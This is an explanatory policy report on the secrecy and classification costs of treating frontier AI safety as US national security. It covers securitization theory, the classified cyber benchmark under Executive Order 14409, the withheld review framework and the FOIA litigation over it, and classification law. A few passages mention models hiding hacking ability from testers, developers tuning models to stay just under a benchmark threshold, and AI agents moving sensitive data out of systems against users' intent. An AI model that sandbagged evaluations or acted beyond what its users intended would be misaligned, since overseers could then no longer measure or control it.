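# Secrecy and classification costs of treating frontier AI safety as national security

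## What does it mean to treat AI safety as national security?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and frontier AI safety is the work of finding out what harm those models could do and how to prevent it. Until recently, the companies that build the models, universities, nonprofits and a few small civilian government offices did most of this work. Defense and intelligence agencies now do a growing share of it, especially in the United States. The newest models can find and exploit flaws in software, and officials fear they could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The agencies know a great deal about attacks and weapons, but they work largely in secret, and safety research has so far depended on outsiders who can read results, repeat tests and point out errors.

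### Securitization

Political scientists call this kind of shift securitization. The standard account is *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. In this account, someone with standing presents an issue as an existential threat to something people value, usually the state, though it can be humanity as a whole. They insist that the issue cannot wait, and on that basis ask for exceptional measures that ordinary politics would not allow. The issue is securitized only if an audience accepts the claim. The theory calls the attempt itself a securitizing move.

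Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) point out in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that a successful securitization shows that the portrayal of a threat persuaded people, but doesn't show whether the danger is real. Real dangers can also stay in ordinary politics for decades, as road deaths have.

The same two researchers coded 25 American texts on AI, from government agencies, technical organizations and the press, and found two ways of talking about it as a security matter. In threat talk, speakers name an adversary, stress urgency, and justify secrecy and wide discretion for the government. Risk talk is about diffuse future harms, and it leads to safety margins, monitoring and regulation. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI said national security was at stake, yet "risk" and "regulation" were the leading codes in it, at 42% and 20%. Twenty-five texts are too few to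 show how common each way of talking is, and the coding doesn't measure what agencies did afterward. But the order does show that a government can call AI a national-security problem and still turn to ordinary regulatory tools.

### Three decisions that people take for one

"Treating AI safety as national security" can mean that officials say AI risk threatens the nation, that they give safety work to defense or intelligence agencies, or that they classify that work. People often conflate these meanings, but in practice one can easily happen without the others.

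The American center for testing AI models, CAISSI, works on national security risks from within a civilian agency, the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its official description, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives it the job of leading "unclassified evaluations" of AI capabilities that may pose such risks, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

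Security agencies can work in the open too. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, is one of the most secretive American agencies. In October 2026, it joined CAISSI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in publishing ten practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions its user did not intend, such as breaking into a system or moving sensitive data out of it (NSA, 2026). The practices are voluntary, and members of a NIST consortium commented on them, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

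A government can take drastic national security measures on AI without involving an intelligence agency or classifying anything. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the AI company Anthropic a letter directing it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two of its newest models. Anthropic ended up suspending access for all customers. Lutnick cited national security, though he runs a civilian department. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the London defense think tank RUSI, quotes the letter.

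Secrecy can also occur without classification. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported in November that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research. Because the center's job is unclassified testing, an official could stop publication just by declining to post the reports.

So the three decisions are separable but not independent. Once an intelligence agency takes on a task, its staff use classified sources, write on classified networks and carry the classification markings over to what they produce. The safety work then becomes secret without anyone having decided that it should be. Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, deliberately combines all three decisions by using a classified process to set the threshold for the models that the government hopes to see before release.

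### How the United States classifies information

The basic rules come from Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials with delegated authority may classify something in the first place. The official has to find several things:

- The government owns the information, controls it, or had it produced.
- It falls under one of eight headings, which include military plans, intelligence sources and methods, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities of systems that national security depends on.
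- Its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, in a way the official can identify or describe.

Where there is significant doubt, the order tells officials to leave the information unclassified.

The expected damage fixes the level. Confidential stands for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

A person needs a clearance to read classified information. The government grants one if, after a background investigation, it finds that it can trust the person with material up to a given level. The holder must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need-to-know, meaning that an official task requires that particular information. A scientist with a Top Secret clearance therefore has no right to see another agency's classified AI test results out of curiosity. Foreign nationals ordinarily cannot get a clearance, which matters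 because the AI field recruits internationally.

Most classified documents are produced by derivative classification. Anyone who quotes, paraphrases or summarizes classified material in a new document must carry over the marking, and doesn't need classifying authority to do so. Suppose a tester reads a Secret report on how a foreign service breaks into a certain kind of network, and builds a test from it to see whether a commercial AI model could do the same. The test, the transcripts and the write-up are Secret to the extent that they reveal what was in the report, even though no official has asked whether publishing the model's score would hurt anyone. Writers mark each paragraph separately, which softens the effect somewhat because an agency can release the unclassified parts. But a collection of unclassified facts can become classified if together they reveal something that none of them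 reveals alone.

Controlled unclassified information is a less restrictive category that dates from a 2010 executive order. It covers unclassified material that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect, such as export-controlled technical data. Readers need a lawful government purpose but not a security clearance. The marking restricts handling inside government but does not by itself exempt a document from public release.

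### Secrets of other kinds

Much of what outsiders cannot see about AI models was never classified. Companies use contracts and trade-secret law to keep their training methods, test results and security arrangements confidential. A company can lift that confidentiality whenever it likes, and an employee who breaches it usually faces a lawsuit. By contrast, the government decides when to release classified information, and someone who leaks it may go to prison.

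Governments also have a privilege for their own deliberations, which protects drafts, advice and recommendations written before a decision, on the theory that officials will not speak frankly if every memo becomes public. It generally does not protect purely factual material or the decision itself.

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to federal records, has a separate exemption for each of these:

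- Exemption 1 covers properly classified information.
- Exemption 3 covers information that some other statute tells or allows an agency to withhold (the NSA has such a statute for its own activities).
- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that an agency got from a company or other outsider.
- Exemption 5 covers privileged communications within and between agencies, deliberations included.

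An agency that refuses to release a test report on a company's model may therefore cite Exemption 4 or 5 without mentioning classification. The reason it gives affects what a requester can try next. If the agency cites Exemption 4, the company could consent to the release of its own secrets, and if it cites Exemption 5, a court could order it to separate the facts from the advice and release them. Neither option helps much if the report is classified Secret.

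### New names for the testing institutes

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on February 14, 2025. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the new name better fitted the institute's focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The change included a new criminal misuse team, in partnership with the Home Office, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

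How much changed is debatable. In TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*, Kyle says the institute's work "won't change". The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, from an American research group critical of the industry, emphasizes the UK institute's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research arm. It interprets the partnership as a sign that the government was turning to the use of frontier AI in defense. Both can be right, since the UK institute stayed in a civilian department but gained a military partner.

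The American case is less clear. On June 3, 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The new name dropped "safety" but did not add "security". In remarks reported by CIO Dive, Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics* (Carvao, 2025) describes the change as a move toward innovation, speed and competition with other countries, which seems the better reading of the name alone. RUSI counts it as part of a drift from safety to security, a reading that depends on the center's mandate rather than its name. The second renaming, to CAISSI in autumn 2026, is very weak evidence of securitization because it followed a presidential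 order that agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

The NSA's own part began earlier, when its director, General Paul Nakasone, announced an AI Security Center on September 28, 2023, according to Associated Press' *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023). The center was to develop best practices, evaluation methods and risk frameworks for adopting AI safely across the national-security agencies and the defense industry, according to the U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*. That is a narrower job than making frontier models safe for everybody. Still, NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, which describes the center under its present name, defines the field as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing", and many AI safety researchers could describe their own work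 that way. A wider reorganization of the agency into five mission centers, with new ones for AI, China and cyber, was due to begin in October 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* (2026).

### The costs and the promised benefit

Secrecy can hurt safety work in several ways. Researchers cannot check or build on results they are not allowed to read. Legislators, journalists and outside experts lose the ability to judge whether the government's decisions are sound. Developers may need vetted staff to handle part of their security work, and may be unable to share what they learned from an incident. AI laws also often exempt national security entirely, as the EU's AI Act does for systems used exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes.

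Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration frames model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy, and that this overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He was referring to the choice of the director of national intelligence to lead the president's new Super Intelligence Force. RUSI objects more narrowly to a threshold whose criteria outsiders cannot see. It accepts that frontier AI warrants some security attention and does not regard government access to models as illegitimate in itself. The EU's AI Office can also demand such access, under powers set out in a published statute.

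However, treating AI safety as national security can also bring expertise, secure facilities, intelligence about what adversaries are doing, and money. The money matters because CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press.

An episode in December 2026 suggests what the expertise is good for. AI companies had disclosed new findings about weaknesses in encryption, including a method that Anthropic said quantum computers could use even against codes designed to resist them. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that within days the NSA told the agencies that run national-security systems to upgrade, and to isolate and monitor whatever they could not fix immediately. The NSA also told the public, in a joint statement with two other federal bodies, that there was no immediate and widespread threat.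 Few civilian offices could have given either message with the same authority. But both messages were public, so the episode is stronger evidence for the value of the NSA's knowledge than for that of its secrecy.

### Do predictions of securitization bring it about?

In the spring of 2025, the policy writer Anton Leicht's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* disputed the assumption, found in much of the writing on this subject, that AI will inevitably move into national security. Leicht uses "securitization" a little differently from Buzan and his colleagues. For him, AI becomes more securitized whenever decisions about its development, spread or use pass from civilian and commercial decision-makers to the national-security world, whatever anyone says about existential threats.

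Leicht was responding to *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in which great powers threaten sabotage to deter one another from building destabilizing AI. *Situational Awareness*, an essay published the year before, had taken for granted that the government would take over advanced AI. Leicht thought the facts did not yet support that assumption. Private money was paying for the technology, competition among American companies was keeping it ahead, and the governing coalition disliked both federal spending and interference with the tech industry. He did not see the Pentagon buying large amounts of computing power or important researchers moving there.

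Leicht argues that many people predicted it because they had something to gain. Leading AI companies could use close ties to the government to keep newer rivals out. Defense contractors profit from the expectation that the Pentagon is about to buy. Safety advocates had found that a Republican administration might protect a strategic asset but would never regulate a commercial product. Others say "the government will step in" when they only mean that AI is going to be a very big deal. Because these people are prominent, everyone else starts preparing for the future they describe, rewriting proposals in the language of security and spending money accordingly. This preparation gradually brings about what they predicted, without a debate over whether it is a good idea. Leicht thinks that debate is urgent because the change is hard to undo once information is privileged, companies have contracts,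 and the Pentagon has a budget line to defend.

The weakness in Leicht's argument is that he infers motive from who stands to gain, and people with something to gain can also be right. He concedes this, and he allows that an outside shock could override all the barriers he lists. Later events don't settle whether the essays caused the shift. By late 2026 the United States had a classified threshold for frontier models and an intelligence chief in charge of AI policy, which is what a self-fulfilling prophecy would produce. But AI companies had also disclosed that year that their models were involved in cyberattacks, and the government might have reacted the same way without these essays. *Situational Awareness* and *Superintelligence Strategy* cannot have started the shift, because in 2023, before either came out, the NSA had opened its center and Biden's order had named national security.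 They may well have sped it up, though, which is most of what Leicht accuses the prophets of doing.

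## What has the US government kept secret about testing frontier models?

The classified threshold for frontier models comes from section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order is public, and its full text is in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 makes only one thing classified, but by November the government was withholding much more.

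### What the order provides

Section 3 gave three departments 60 days, until August 1, to build a test for AI models and a program around it. The departments were the Treasury; the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), acting through the NSA; and Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They had to consult several other officials, including the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House, and the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST.

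The test, in section 3(a), is a "classified benchmarking process" that measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as breaking into a practice network, that testers use to compare models. The agencies must also set a threshold, and a model that reaches it is a "covered frontier model". The test covers only cyber capabilities, so the ability to help someone grow a dangerous pathogen, or a tendency to ignore users' instructions, would not qualify a model.

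The order then leaves "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, and people disagree about what that covers. The preceding words are about where the threshold should lie, so the plainest reading is that the director sets it. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* describes the director as also making the final decision on each model. In *CAISI Letter*, addressed to two White House officials, Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote that the director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers, which section 3(a) allows "as appropriate". Setting the threshold alone would be an occasional decision, but a director who also rules on each model and on who hears the result would control the whole program.

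Either way, the final decision belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST, as Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, points out. NIST isn't on the list of those the director must consult about the determination, although CAISSI is part of it.

Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model;
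- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, and the order doesn't limit how long they may have it before the public does. An earlier draft of the order reportedly asked for 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

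Government access comes with conditions on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and nondisclosure, which mostly protect the developer. An unreleased model is valuable to rivals and thieves, and few companies would share one without such terms. But these conditions add a layer of secrecy separate from classification, and the order leaves open whether government testers could publish a finding that the developer wants kept private.

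Section 3(c) bars anyone from reading the section as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but it doesn't limit the government's other powers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that led it to suspend two models. *Baffling* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government then worked with the company to strengthen security before the models came back. The government also worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 debuted on July 9, and on July 21 Google said it had given the government early access to a model called 3.5 Flash Cyber. So developers were already cooperating before the framework existed, and they had just seen a company suspend models after a government letter, even without a license requirement. A developer that thought the NSA had misjudged its model couldn't rely on the order in court, because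 section 5 denies everyone enforceable rights under it.

The order uses the word "classified" once, to describe the "benchmarking process". It does not apply the word to the framework, the names of the participating companies, the choice of trusted partners or the legal basis for all of it.

### A framework for participants only

An administration official said the framework was complete by August 1. On August 4 the White House went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies but would not release it to anyone else. At the time, Forlini could not tell whether the companies were looking at a final text.

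The public got a general description of the framework. According to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), it applied to certain models whose developers do not release their code. A day after the meeting, The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that officials might extend it to open models, which anyone can download and run. That would have subjected a small company that publishes open models to terms it had never seen, while its largest competitors had reviewed those terms with the White House.

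Complaints came from both the left and the right. In the Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, the technology policy analyst Neil Chilson accepted that the benchmark might merit secrecy but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the decision to block publication disappointing. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, filed his own FOIA request and argued that a final agency decision is a textbook public record. Theresa Payton, a chief information officer in the Bush White House, said nobody had a good understanding of what would land a model in the "penalty box". *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organizations from the left and the right wrote to the White House in September asking it to publish the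 framework. The framework was still unpublished when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* came out that month.

The White House gave two answers, both reported in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The first was that parts of the evaluation have to stay secret because tests bearing on national security could contain classified information. That is reasonable, but hardly any of the critics had asked for the tests. In the second, a spokesperson said that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". This amounts to saying that officials could release some of the material and had chosen not to.

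### Sixty pages, all withheld

Protect Democracy is an American nonprofit that campaigns and sues over abuses of executive power. On August 7 it filed FOIA requests with the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. It asked for the text of the framework, the names of the participants, the terms on which they took part, and the legal authority for the program.

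Protect Democracy also asked the agencies to act quickly. In its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), it said the records would be useful for only a matter of weeks, because Congress might have to decide by September 30 whether to renew a law that affected the program. GOLD EAGLE is a clearinghouse, of the kind Section 2 of the order called for, through which companies and the government deal with software vulnerabilities. Protect Democracy (2026) told the court that GOLD EAGLE relied on that law's protections, which were about to expire. Legislators were therefore debating whether to keep those protections without knowing the terms on which companies had joined.

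According to a declaration that Protect Democracy (2026) filed with the court, neither the Treasury nor the export-control bureau had acknowledged the request by September 1. Protect Democracy sued that day and asked the court to order the release of all unclassified material in the request by the end of the month. In a joint filing on September 15, it narrowed the request to four items: the framework's text, the terms of GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the records setting out the legal authority for both programs.

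On October 30 ONCD replied, on behalf of all four defendants, that it would release nothing. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal and notes that it came despite an agreement between the two sides in September. The details come from a small blog, in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which links to the letter and index that Protect Democracy posted. The index is a Vaughn index, a list in which an agency describes each record it is withholding, and its legal ground for doing so, without revealing the contents. It has 30 entries and covers 60 pages:

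| Record | Pages | Date (2026) | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24 | 5 |
| 28 messages (emails and one Commerce letter) telling AI labs which trusted partners could have a covered model early | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The government is treating the framework as classified by claiming Exemption 1, though the order never described it that way. This is hard to reconcile with the August meeting. If the seven pages were already classified on August 4, everyone who read them needed a clearance. Otherwise, officials classified them after going through them with private companies. The rules allow officials to classify a document even after someone has requested it under FOIA, provided a senior official is involved. The companies may instead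 have seen a version without the secret parts, but then the government would have trouble defending its claim that it cannot separate out a single releasable passage.

The letter cites the risk of "grave damage to national security" as the reason for applying Exemption 1. That wording doesn't match the standard for either Secret or Top Secret, so it doesn't show which classification level the framework has.

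The other grounds for withholding the framework look weaker. The government bases its Exemption 3 claim on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats and defenses that companies share with the government. But the government wrote the framework itself, so it is unclear which parts a company would have shared. Under Exemption 5, the government claims privileges for deliberations, presidential communications and legal advice. The privilege for deliberations generally doesn't cover final decisions, as Hammond argued in August. The privilege for presidential communications is more promising because it can cover final documents. However, Exemption 5 is for communications inside the government, and the White House had gone through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which doesn't help the government's case.

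The only record the government identified about the program's legal authority is a draft executive order from nine days before Trump signed the final version. Officials don't need a statute to look at a model that a company volunteers to show them, so Protect Democracy's claim that the program has no legal authority seems too strong. But they may need more than the company's consent to decide which of its customers get the model first. If the agencies could find nothing better than a draft order, they may simply be relying on the president's word.

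The 28 messages start on June 25, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were clearing trusted partners before the rules for choosing them were finished. The government argues that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists that the labs submitted for national-security purposes. This is the most plausible of its reasons, because companies guard their customer lists and an attacker would want to know who holds an unreleased model that is good at hacking.

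The index has no entry for the terms of GOLD EAGLE. Either the agencies have no such document or their search missed it.

An agency's index gives only the agency's own argument that it may withhold records, and a judge can reject that argument or ask to read the records in private. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions.

### The reports CAISSI stopped publishing

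The order doesn't mention CAISSI, and the center's evaluations are unclassified by design. But on June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House had restricted the center. According to Gizmodo's summary of that story, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who told the center to stop publishing its reports. His office refused Protect Democracy's request in October. People familiar with the matter told the *Journal* that some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISSI was already doing.

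Budd wrote to Cairncross and to the president's science adviser on June 26 to ask that the center be allowed to publish "to the extent possible". He does not oppose the NSA's role, and his letter praises the agency's "world-class cybersecurity expertise". He argued that open findings help all AI researchers, and that the center had been showing American businesses where Chinese models were unsafe. Its reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek, for instance, had described serious security vulnerabilities in the company's models.

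The halt was partial. The center, then still called CAISI, finished an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on July 8 and published its findings. It judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which had come out in February. Later that month the center and its British counterpart, UK AISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. NIST also lists the October guidance on AI incidents and an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on August 14.

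So the Associated Press overstated things when it reported in November that the center "has stopped publishing its research". The three models are all Chinese, which suggests that the instruction mainly affects the center's findings about American ones. The pattern would make sense for an administration that wants to warn people off Chinese products and stay on good terms with American developers, but no official has confirmed it.

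The center has reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the president's AI Action Plan told it to study both and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick about these reports on August 13. Khanna (2026) asked whether the center would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship. He also asked for the specific justifications for three other reported events: the removal of two directors within months, the disappearance of documents about the center's testing agreements with companies, and the block on its model assessment reports. Secrecy about cyber capabilities cannot explain the missing propaganda findings, because reporting that a chatbot avoids the subject of Tiananmen Square doesn't help anyone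 break into a network.

Khanna set a deadline of September 1. In November the White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the center and instead offered a statement about the president's new Super Intelligence Force. The government had still given no official reason for the halt. The letters from Budd and Khanna both rely on press reports, so they show that legislators of both parties took the story seriously but don't independently confirm who gave the order or why. Khanna also wrote as a member of the minority, which an agency can ignore fairly safely, but the Democrats take control of the House in January.

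Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials there could alter or mute findings that embarrass the industry. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Two anonymous sources are thin evidence, and the arrangement they describe is informal. But if they are right, the people who decide whether to publish a report work for the same White House that negotiates with the companies.

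### How good are the reasons for secrecy?

The case for a classified benchmark is fairly strong. If the NSA builds test tasks from unrepaired flaws, or from methods it uses against foreign networks, publishing them would help attackers and warn the targets. It would also spoil the test, because a developer that knew the tasks could train its model to do well on them, or just badly enough to stay under the threshold. The order lets the agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate." A company could learn how its model did, and an outside scientist might, but the agencies don't have to tell either of them.

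None of this applies easily to the framework. A description of who may apply, how long the review takes, what the government may do with the model and how a company can object would not help anyone attack a network. If the document mentions the threshold or some detail of the tests, officials could black out that passage. The government may also be withholding the document partly because there is little in it. Seven pages is short for a program that affects the release of the world's most powerful AI models.

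Critics also worry that outsiders can't tell whether the classified benchmark is any good. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute says in the institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks". AI benchmarks often have wrong answers or broken scoring, and outside researchers usually find the errors. A secret benchmark may have just as many. The NSA has excellent testers who could catch some of them, but they would have to work without the many outside researchers who normally help.

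RUSI, a think tank, warns that a secret threshold could lead to fragmentation, the exclusion of allies, and capture. If several governments each measure models against their own secret test, a developer cannot design for all of them and nobody can compare the results. The EU, by contrast, has set out its evaluation powers in a published law. Allies have a more immediate problem because their banks and hospitals run the same software as American ones. An allied government that can't see the criteria can't tell why one of its companies failed to become a trusted partner, or whether a model that the NSA let through would have passed its own test. Britain may do better than most because it already shares intelligence with the United States, and the two countries' joint report on Kimi K3 shows that their testers can also work together publicly.

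Capture means that the companies under review shape the review for their own benefit. The framework gives them unusually good opportunities to do this. Section 3(b) has the agencies design the framework "with AI developers", the large developers went through it with the White House while others could not read it, and the trusted partners come from the labs' own customer lists. A startup cannot prepare for a review whose terms it doesn't know, and a bank that buys its AI from a smaller developer cannot expect the early warning that a rival bank gets as an OpenAI customer. Leicht predicted in 2025 that leading companies would use close ties to the government in this way.

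Protect Democracy also fears favoritism by the government. It argues that the administration has a record of playing companies off against one another, and notes in its complaint that two of the leading developers were reportedly preparing some of the largest public offerings in history. Delaying a flagship model by a few weeks at such a time could move a great deal of money. So far there is no public evidence that officials have used the framework to reward or punish anyone. The best evidence on the question would be the 28 messages about trusted partners, which the government is withholding in full.

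## Can AI safety research be classified?

The government could withhold its framework for testing frontier models because officials had written it. But most AI safety research comes from companies, universities and nonprofits, and under current law officials cannot classify a private paper just because its findings are alarming. The government has other ways to block a paper or deny a researcher access to the model it studies. Most of these apply only to people who have taken government money or signed a government form, but a few also apply to people who have done neither.

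### What the classification order covers

Executive Order 13526 is still in force. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises classification, treated it as the source of the current rules in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026). The order mostly does not cover private research, because it requires the government to own or control the information (ISOO, *Executive Order 13526*, 2009). The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* likewise describes the policy as protecting "government-held information".

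The order defines "control" as the authority of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it, so an agency can't gain control of a university's results by deciding that they are dangerous. Under the operating manual for contractors with clearances, the government can classify work that a contractor developed on its own only if the work incorporates classified information the contractor had already seen, or if the government first acquires a proprietary interest in it. When a company hands its results to an agency, the agency can classify its own analysis of them, but the company can still publish the results unless it has agreed otherwise.

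The order also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research "not clearly related to the national security". This adds limited protection, because officials already can't classify private research under the order, and the official who wants to classify something also judges whether its connection to national security is clear. A study of why chatbots make arithmetic mistakes would probably remain unclassified, but an official could easily argue that a study of how a model hides its hacking ability from testers is related to national security, even if the researchers considered it basic science.

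Officials are not allowed to classify information to hide lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, and they are supposed to leave doubtful cases unclassified. But researchers cannot easily hold them to these rules. The rule on doubtful cases, for instance, creates no right that a court can enforce. People who lawfully hold the information can challenge its classification within the agency and then appeal to an interagency panel. Outsiders can request a declassification review of a particular document if they know enough about it to make the request.

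Researchers working under a federal contract or grant who produce information they believe needs classification must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. A lab with no federal connection has no such duty.

### Research that the government pays for

National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in September 1985, covers federally funded research. Defense officials had been trying to keep unclassified papers away from Soviet scientists, universities had objected, and the directive mostly gave the universities what they wanted. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, as distinct from product development and other work usually kept proprietary or secret. An agency that thinks fundamental research needs protection has to classify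 it, preferably before awarding the money. Otherwise, the agency can't restrict how researchers do or report the work, except where a statute allows.

The Bush administration reaffirmed the directive even in November 2001, only two months after the September 11 attacks. But it is only presidential policy, so another president could replace it by signing a new one. It also fits some AI safety work badly. A professor's experiments on deception in language models are clearly fundamental research, but a company's pre-release product testing looks more like industrial development.

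Outside fundamental research, an agency can restrict publication by contract without classifying anything. The Pentagon's standard disclosure clause forbids a contractor to release unclassified information about the contract without the contracting officer's written approval, which the contractor must request at least ten business days before release. The clause makes an exception if the officer has determined in writing that the project is fundamental research. Researchers who want to publish therefore need to settle whether their project qualifies before they sign. Many universities refuse contracts that let a sponsor veto papers.

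People who get access to the most sensitive intelligence sign an agreement to prepublication review, which requires them to submit later writing on related subjects to the government before anyone else sees it. This duty continues after they leave the job. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take all the profits from a former CIA officer's book about the fall of Saigon because he had skipped the review, although the government had not claimed that the book contained classified information. An AI researcher who spends two years on classified testing and then joins a university may have to submit papers on similar topics for the rest of her career. The executive order's procedure for challenging classification doesn't apply to documents under this kind of review.

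### Restricted Data and the Progressive case

The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, is the main exception to the rule that the government classifies only its own information. The Act created a category called Restricted Data, which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. Information stays in the category until the government removes it. On the government's reading, a physicist who works out a bomb design alone has produced Restricted Data even if no official has ever seen it, which is why people call such information "born secret".

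In 1979 the government went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, from publishing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The Energy Department had decided that the draft contained Restricted Data, and the Atomic Energy Act allows the government to seek an injunction against someone about to violate it.

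Judge Robert Warren blocked publication in March. He reasoned that blocking it wrongly would infringe the magazine's freedom of speech, but allowing it wrongly could end in nuclear war. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren held that the magazine's case was different, partly because the Atomic Energy Act authorized an injunction, while no statute had done so in the earlier case.

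The information became public anyway. During the case, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a report with sensitive bomb-design information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. In September, a Madison newspaper printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby. The letter contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in its November issue.

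So no appeals court ever ruled on whether "born secret" is constitutional when applied to a private citizen. The case shows that a judge may block publication for six months if the danger looks grave enough and Congress has passed a statute that allows it. It is weak authority for blocking publication by AI researchers, because Congress has passed no such statute for AI.

Restricted Data can still turn up in AI safety work. Suppose a university team asks a chatbot for help with a nuclear weapon, to test the developer's safeguards. If the chatbot gives a correct and still-secret design detail, the transcript may be Restricted Data, even if nobody on the team can tell it is correct. The team could presumably still report that the safeguards failed, without including the answer. Findings about deception, hacking or even biological weapons aren't data on atomic weapons, so the Atomic Energy Act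 doesn't cover them.

### Patent secrecy orders

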